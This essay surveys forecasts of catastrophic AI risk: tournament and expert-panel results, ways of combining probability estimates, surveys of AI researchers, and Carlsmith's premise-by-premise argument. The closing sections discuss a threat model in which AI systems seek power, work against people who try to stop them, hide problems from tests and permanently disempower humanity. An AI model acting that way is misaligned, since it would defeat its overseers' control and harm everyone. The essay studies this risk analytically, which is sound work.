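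The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The closer agreement is partly because this question covered a broader set of disasters than the one about 2100. Still, it suggests that many skeptics saw a danger from AI but thought it was far away.

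Some skeptics also considered their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. When organizers of the earlier tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, so it may hardly matter for a decision like that which group is right.

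Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining dispute to beliefs that go beyond AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

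Readers of a summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online argued about that last difference. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to offer a theory because they can't point to a precedent, while skeptics can just say that nothing like this has ever happened. Another accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception.

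That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the skeptics' records covering this kind of question. The skeptics also failed to convince the concerned group in eight weeks, so the failure to persuade counts against both sides. Some of the concerned participants had strong public forecasting records too.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with participants' 2022 forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI reached the gold medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

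| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column gives each result's likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as one surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

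The Olympiad result has another weakness as evidence. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. A forecast that is too late is proven wrong as soon as the event happens, while one that is too early can't be proven wrong until its date has passed. Early results on questions of this type will therefore tend to count against people who expected slow progress.

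Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Different experts forecast the two subjects, but the comparison suggests that specialists may tend to expect a lot from technology in their field, and that this happened to make the AI experts' forecasts more accurate.

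Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. All of these groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants typically failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

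Simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A trend line also can't help estimate the risk of extinction, because there are no past values to extend.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on these questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the results gave no grounds for dismissing either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% as the opinion of bad forecasters. But there were only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so a weak relationship could still exist.

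### A larger panel

In June 2025, the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people about once a month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

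Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of the early questions. Where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. Both groups expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. Experts were actually forecasting which scenario panelists would choose when 2030 came, and the institute revised its account of the result after readers pointed this out.

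The panel has kept underestimating AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the top score on a test of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which matched the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The gain was smaller than this suggests, because the model solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them.

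Superforecasters have since moved toward the experts. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the averages for people who answered both times:

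| Expected impact of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because superforecasters changed their minds more. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some questions. They expected AI to complete programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

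### The Riemann hypothesis

The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each, was soon tested. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organizations that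 maintain the proof-checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

The proof is consistent with the experts' 60% forecast, but it came surprisingly early. If the experts thought the problem, while unsolved, was equally likely to be solved in any given year, 60% by 2040 would mean about a 7% chance by 20 November 2026. The same calculation gives about 12% for an expert who said 81%, and 3% for one who said 30%, so the proof is roughly four-to-one evidence in favor of the expert who said 81%. The early date also fits the failure described in the previous section, when top human and AI forecasters gave such a result only a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

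### New estimates of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall estimates and those of four leading AI models.

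| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures can be roughly compared with the tournament's estimates of catastrophe by 2100, which were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters, but not with its 3% and 0.38%, which were about extinction. The new panel's 5% is between the two catastrophe estimates. That doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022, because different people answered. The new panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while a large share of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. Some of the original gap between experts and superforecasters may have come from who counted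 as an expert.

The institute's summary doesn't include a superforecaster median alongside these, so readers can't tell from it whether superforecasters have also moved toward experts on catastrophe. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62%.

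The AI models' estimate of 12.3% is almost the same as the 2022 experts' and nearly six times the superforecasters'. The models are a poor tiebreaker, though, because AI systems have a proven forecasting record only on questions that resolve within months. Their training data also probably included many of the published estimates, so a match with some of those isn't independent support.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

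Someone could reason that experts were more accurate about AI progress, so people should trust them about AI catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration shows why this is too quick. If only very capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI)

The skeptics gave capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and their overall estimate of 0.12% implies about a 0.13% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The same calculation for the concerned group gives about 23%. Dividing one group median by another is rough, but the difference is far too large for that to matter. Even if the skeptics became certain that capable AI was coming, their overall estimate would rise only to 0.13%. The groups therefore disagree almost entirely about how likely capable AI is to cause a catastrophe, and an AI winning a medal in mathematics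 is little evidence about that.

Earlier arrival can still raise the risk, because AI that arrives in 2035 has 65 years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AI that arrives in 2095 has five. Earlier arrival also gives governments and companies less time to prepare. If skeptics who expected humans to remain in charge until 2450 now expect AI to take charge this century, they should worry more about this century, since some of the danger they expected later would come sooner.

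Forecasters give higher risk estimates when they assume faster AI progress. In the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Experts on the new panel gave a risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A fivefold increase would raise a superforecaster's estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%. That would be a big change for someone who had relied on the lower number, but it is still below the 3% that experts gave in 2022, before they had seen most of the recent progress.

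The rest of the disagreement concerns whether AI systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Superforecasters may know more than AI researchers about society's response, which depends on how governments and armies behave in a crisis. AI researchers have better evidence about the goals that training produces. But someone who hears only "3%" and "0.38%" can't combine the two kinds of knowledge.

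People can also predict fast AI progress and think AI will be safe. Many enthusiasts expected AI to excel at mathematics and to make the world richer and healthier. When their predictions about mathematics come true, they gain as much credit as people who made the same predictions but expected AI to kill everyone.

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so if he has, that will be nine-to-one evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. Both groups gave extinction by 2030 such a low probability that survival until then won't favor either group.

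## What is gained and lost when unexplained estimates are combined?

Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens in 1% of cases. Two equally good experts look at a new case, and each puts the risk at 20%. If they relied on the same evidence, someone who hears both should also say 20%. If they relied on independent evidence, the right answer is about 86%.

When two experts both estimate a 20% risk, the combined estimate should depend on whether they relied on the same evidence. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 cases end in disaster, and each expert looks for a warning sign that appears before all 100 disasters but also in 400 of the 9,900 safe cases. An expert who sees the sign says 20%, because 100 of the 500 cases with the sign end in disaster, and an expert who doesn't see it says 0%. If both experts look for the same sign, they always agree, and the risk when they both say 20% is 20%. But if they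 look for different signs whose false alarms are unrelated, only about 16 safe cases will have both signs. Both experts will then say 20% in about 116 cases, of which 100 are disasters, so the risk in those cases is about 86%.

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give the general formula for experts with independent evidence. For two experts who say x₁ and x₂, and a base rate of μ, it is:

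P = (1 − μ)x₁x₂ / [(1 − μ)x₁x₂ + μ(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)]

If the base rate is 20% instead of 1%, the formula gives 20%, because neither expert has learned anything. If it is 40%, the formula gives about 9%, because both experts have found reassuring evidence. So two estimates of 20% can justify an answer of 9%, 20% or 86%, and a listener who has only the estimates can't tell which is right. People disagree about the base rate for extinction from AI.

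### Three kinds of average

Most people who combine estimates use some kind of average. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 12.2% and the median, or middle estimate, is 1%. The *geometric mean of odds* is also about 1%. It is found by converting each probability to odds, taking the fifth root of their product, and converting the result back to a probability.

| | Original estimates | If the highest rises to 90% | If the lowest falls to one in a billion |
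|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the arithmetic mean's 12.2 percentage points, while the mean would barely change if the most optimistic expert said one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low estimates, and a single estimate of 0% makes it zero.

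Which average is best depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right model of the world and the listener doesn't know which, the listener should use the mean. If all five are making rough estimates from the same evidence, one extreme estimate should count for less, so the median or the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. For everyday probabilities the choice hardly matters. Arieli and his coauthors found forecasts of a 60%, 77% and 90% chance of rain in Tel Aviv, and all three kinds of average fall between 75% and 79%. For the five experts above, the choice changes the answer by a factor of 12.

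Forecasters often *extremize* an average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Baron and colleagues (2014) explained in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* why this can help. Someone who should say 98% has much more room to err downward than upward, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. Forecasters who know that they have only part of the evidence also rightly give less extreme forecasts, but the group as a whole has more evidence than any of its members. Satopää and colleagues (2014) raised the geometric mean of odds to a power estimated from data. In a test on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, this method beat several common ways of combining forecasts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar proved in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) that, in their model, a small push toward the extremes is more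 likely to improve an average of this type than to harm it.

But extremizing can go badly wrong with rare disasters. Independent evidence should push a combined estimate away from the base rate, whereas extremizing pushes it away from 50%, and the base rate for a catastrophe is usually nowhere near 50%. In the example of the two experts, the average odds are 1 to 4, and squaring them gives 1 to 16, or about 6%. If the experts had independent evidence, that would be right for a base rate of 50%. With a base rate of 1%, the right answer is 86%, so squaring moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

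### How much is a crowd worth?

Combining forecasts often works, as it did in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. Averaging helps because different people's mistakes partly cancel out, but they cancel less when people make the same mistakes.

If *n* experts are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

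n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, 100 experts are worth only about 3.3 independent ones. Gregory Lewis's claim that an average of 100 guesses is ten times as accurate as a single guess assumes independence; with this correlation, the average would be only 1.8 times as accurate. Adding another 900 similar experts would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Adding one expert whose errors were unrelated to the others', with the right weight in the average, would raise the total from 3.3 to 4.3. So a listener who has already heard from many AI researchers might learn more from one good historian of arms control than from another hundred AI researchers.

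Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of extinction, because measuring it requires outcomes to compare the forecasts with. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to each other probably share many errors, and they share more when they adjust their estimates toward their colleagues' before reporting them. Close agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because shared errors can also produce it.

Estimates from AI systems are an extreme case of judgments that are probably not independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The mean answer was 10.2%, and 90% of the models' answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points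 on the mean. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the question and published answers to it may have been in the models' training data. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might be because they assess the risk better or because they retained more of the same literature.

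### The best that a listener can do with numbers alone

Arieli and colleagues worked out how well any rule for combining forecasts can do if the person using it knows neither the base rate nor what evidence the experts have. They compared each rule with an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' evidence. A rule's *regret* is the worst-case average squared gap between its forecast and the ideal forecaster's.

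Without further assumptions, no rule for combining estimates can guarantee a regret below 0.25, the same guarantee you get by ignoring the experts and always saying 50%. The proof uses two clues that are useless separately but together reveal the answer, like the two coins that Alice and Bob saw.

Listeners can do much better if they know something about how the experts' evidence is related. Suppose one of two experts knows everything the other does and more, but the listener doesn't know which. Taking the mean then has a regret of 0.0625. The best possible rule gives more weight to estimates near 0% or 100%, and cuts the regret to 0.0225. For two experts with independent evidence, Arieli and his coauthors suggest using the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the base rate, then applying the formula for independent evidence. This has a regret of 0.026. Although they derived the two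 rules from different assumptions, a little algebra shows that they are identical whenever the forecasts are within 40 percentage points of each other:

x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂) / [x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂)]

Combining estimates of 1% and 10% this way gives 1.9%. The method favors the lower estimate because a forecaster who is nearly certain has usually learned more. That may not be true of AI risk, where someone who says 1% may have started there and seen nothing to change their mind.

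These guarantees also offer little assurance about rare disasters, because a rule can have very low regret and still fail in the few cases that matter most. When both experts say 20%, the formula gives 20%, even if the true probability is 86%. In the example at the start, this happens in only about 1.2% of cases, so it adds 0.005 to the average squared gap, which is well within the guarantee. Replacing every 1% risk with zero would add only 0.0001.

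In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) improved on these results with a simple rule that combines the logarithms of the experts' odds. They also studied a case closer to AI risk, in which even someone with all the relevant evidence would remain uncertain about the outcome. In that case, their rule has a regret of about 0.0255 for two experts with independent evidence, and no rule can get below 0.0234. If the experts' evidence could be related in any way, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is still 0.25.

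More surprisingly, having many experts doesn't solve the problem, even when their evidence is independent. The ideal forecaster learns more from each new expert, but a listener who doesn't know the base rate can't keep up, and the best guarantee worsens toward 0.25. To see why, suppose that three quarters of a large crowd of experts put a claim at 75% and the rest put it at 25%. Each expert has looked for a favorable sign, and says 75% after seeing it and 25% otherwise. Either of these situations could produce those answers:

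| Base rate | Experts who see the sign if the claim is true | Experts who see it if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 96% | 75% |

The crowd's answers show that the claim is almost certainly true if the base rate is 50%, but almost certainly false if it is 70%. Together, the experts have enough evidence to settle the question, but a listener who knows only their estimates could reach either conclusion.

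### Asking for a little more than a number

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes solving that puzzle by also asking people to predict everyone else's answers. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example, 75% of the experts give the favorable answer, which is an estimate of 75%. If the base rate is 50%, the experts will predict on average that 56% of the crowd will give that answer, so it is "surprisingly popular" and the claim is true. If the base rate is 70%, they will predict 88%, so the favorable answer is less popular than expected and the claim is false. The listener doesn't need to know the base rate, because it can be inferred from the experts' predictions.

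The method can also find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect others to agree. People who know that it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. But it works only if some people have the relevant knowledge and people can predict how others will answer. Nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction in the way that some people know that Harrisburg is the capital, and researchers asked to predict their colleagues' answers may just repeat what they remember from the last survey.

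Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do better on "seed" questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organizers know or soon will. Each expert gives a range of values for every question. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as the experts predicted. Those who do badly enough get no weight.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set experts' weights using some of the seed questions from each of 33 studies and tested those weights on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a score that combined accuracy with precision. They did better because they produced much narrower ranges, though equal weights were slightly more accurate. A study of AI risk could use benchmark results as seed questions, but that would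 show only who predicts benchmarks well, and people with the same forecasts of AI progress disagree enormously about the risk of extinction.

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). They found no single best way to estimate such risks, and recommended that researchers make more use of structured methods for questioning experts. They also complained that researchers often quote poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

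Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict another skilled group's median, doesn't require seed questions or a known outcome. In theory, if everyone expects the others to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to predict them is to do the same.

But reciprocal scoring has a drawback when some forecasters have evidence that others lack. Suppose a forecaster reads a confidential report that raises her estimate of a risk from 1% to 10%, and knows that nobody in the other group has seen it. She is rewarded for predicting that group's median, so she should still say something close to 1%. This can encourage people to withhold what only they know, which is the information a combined forecast most needs. Letting people share evidence first reduces the problem, but she can't share a confidential report.

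### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known combined estimate of AI risk comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it contacted everyone it could find who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to three versions of a question about extinction, each put to a different random group:

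| Probability that people gave to... | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

People who quote this survey can correctly give the view of AI researchers as either 5%, the median, or 16%, the mean. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The geometric mean of odds is undefined because some respondents said 0% and others said 100%.

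The survey's 1,321 answers measure researchers' average opinion to within about 1.2 percentage points, apart from any bias in who replied, but they measure the risk itself less precisely. If the correlation between researchers' errors were 0.3, the average of all 1,321 answers would be about as accurate as the average from 3.3 independent judges.

The wording also affected the estimates. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high, probably because the wording made people think of a particular story. Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among its possible effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. People gave extremely bad effects, such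 as extinction, an average of only 9%, well below 16.2%, even though the category sounds broader and the question assumed very advanced AI. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the estimates.

Forecasts of AI progress varied even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to beat humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers acknowledge that such large differences are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting in general.

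### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure on their own.

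Those facts don't rule out the possibility that skeptics refused to take part. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thought that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions. They would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5% according to AI Impacts. The mean would fall from 16.2% to about 15%. The median is therefore fairly reliable in this respect unless far more skeptics stayed away than the poll suggests.

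The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but women and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often. Those who had studied in Asia tended to give higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate would have pulled the result down.

### Self-selection into the field

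Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results would still reflect bias in who becomes an AI researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily imagine it doing terrible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why combining estimates should help if most of the forecasters share a bias.

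Narayanan and Kapoor are right that averaging can't remove a shared bias, but this bias could make the estimates either too low or too high. People who think AI is dangerous may choose other careers, and those who build it have reasons to believe their work is safe. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, so the field doesn't seem to recruit mainly pessimists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive. They also set those reasons aside because, in their view, people who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates. That may be a fair rule for governments, but someone who just wants the most accurate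 estimate has to consider both biases.

Selection is much stronger in some other surveys. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting on AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, told them to read memos by central figures in the movement, and then presented their answers as the view of the field's leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. A slight change in wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference from the researchers' 16.2%, but people who are already worried about extinction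 are also more likely to attend such an event.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The best substitute for current views is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, although its median of 5% was for a catastrophe, not extinction. Its organizers chose the experts, so the panel is less representative of AI researchers than a survey sent to everyone who publishes. But its members spend longer on their answers, with a median of 44 minutes per survey in the early rounds, and Murphy and colleagues collected more than 460,000 words of rationales in the first three rounds. Readers can use those rationales to look for experts who relied on the same evidence, although experts may not write down everything that influenced them.

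## How far can a mechanistic argument be trusted?

A mechanistic argument lets readers check each step, but someone still has to estimate how likely each step is. Joseph Carlsmith did this for the argument that AI could take power from humanity, and put the overall probability at about 5%. That figure depends a good deal on how he divided the argument into steps and on whether his overall picture of advanced AI is right.

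### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. He has since moved to Anthropic, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He argues that such a system could have a reason to seek power even if nobody intended it to, because power helps with most goals. It would then work against anyone who tried to stop it, so he thinks losing control of one would be worse than an ordinary industrial accident.

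Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070... | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
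| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that outcome destroys most of the future's value | 95% | 5.1% |

The figure for timelines comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He thinks the incentives to build systems that plan will probably be strong because planning is useful for so many tasks, though collections of narrow systems might do the same tasks. He found the difficulty of alignment much harder to judge. Developers don't directly choose the goals that training produces, but they may be able to train out most power-seeking, and tests should expose many of the remaining problems unless a system hides them.

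If safe systems are much harder to build, he expects less careful developers to use dangerous ones and pressure others to follow. But a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and the world might respond well to a disaster of that size, so he puts the chance of disempowerment at 40%. He says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also calls the overall probability a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or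 two for such cases.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to roughly double the total. He gave only the new total in his note about the change, so the revised figure is closer to a bare estimate than the original was.

AI progress since then has made the premises about timelines and incentives look more likely. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives about 10%. Beyond that, further progress can raise the estimate only by making the later premises more likely, perhaps by leaving people less time to prepare.

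### How the number of steps changes the answer

Carlsmith explains why he believes or doubts each premise, but his reasons don't justify putting alignment difficulty at 40% rather than 55%. In that respect he has replaced one unexplained estimate with six, and small differences in them compound when they are multiplied.

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
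| 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Few people can tell whether a claim about future AI deserves 70% or 90%, but using one figure rather than the other for all six steps changes the final probability by a factor of more than four. The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from a careers organization, breaks a similar argument into five claims, and Carlsmith's own appendix has a version with three.

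Yudkowsky calls one common mistake with such chains the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump went on to win the nomination. After he had survived four stages, Silver's method still implied only a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets priced that chance at 74%.

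Surviving four stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to survive the rest. Every probability in a chain should allow for this, but Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after several surprises. Similarly, a burglar who has already picked nine locks has a good chance with the tenth. This may help explain why people seem to forget to multiply when they judge a chain of events, as van Gelder suggested in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016).

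Yudkowsky adds that people may overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid giving probabilities near 0% or 100%. A skeptic can therefore get a tiny overall probability from almost anyone by adding more stages.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities allowed for the earlier steps, and he wanted more examples of how well the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so one surprising nomination doesn't settle the matter.

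Nate Soares, who shares many of Yudkowsky's views, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to drift toward 50% on every step. Putting 50% on every step gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own numbers for the three-step version, 85%, 95% and 95%, come to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six steps, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake. Carlsmith's three-step version also gives about 5%, but he had tried to make its numbers consistent with the six-step version, so the agreement isn't independent support.

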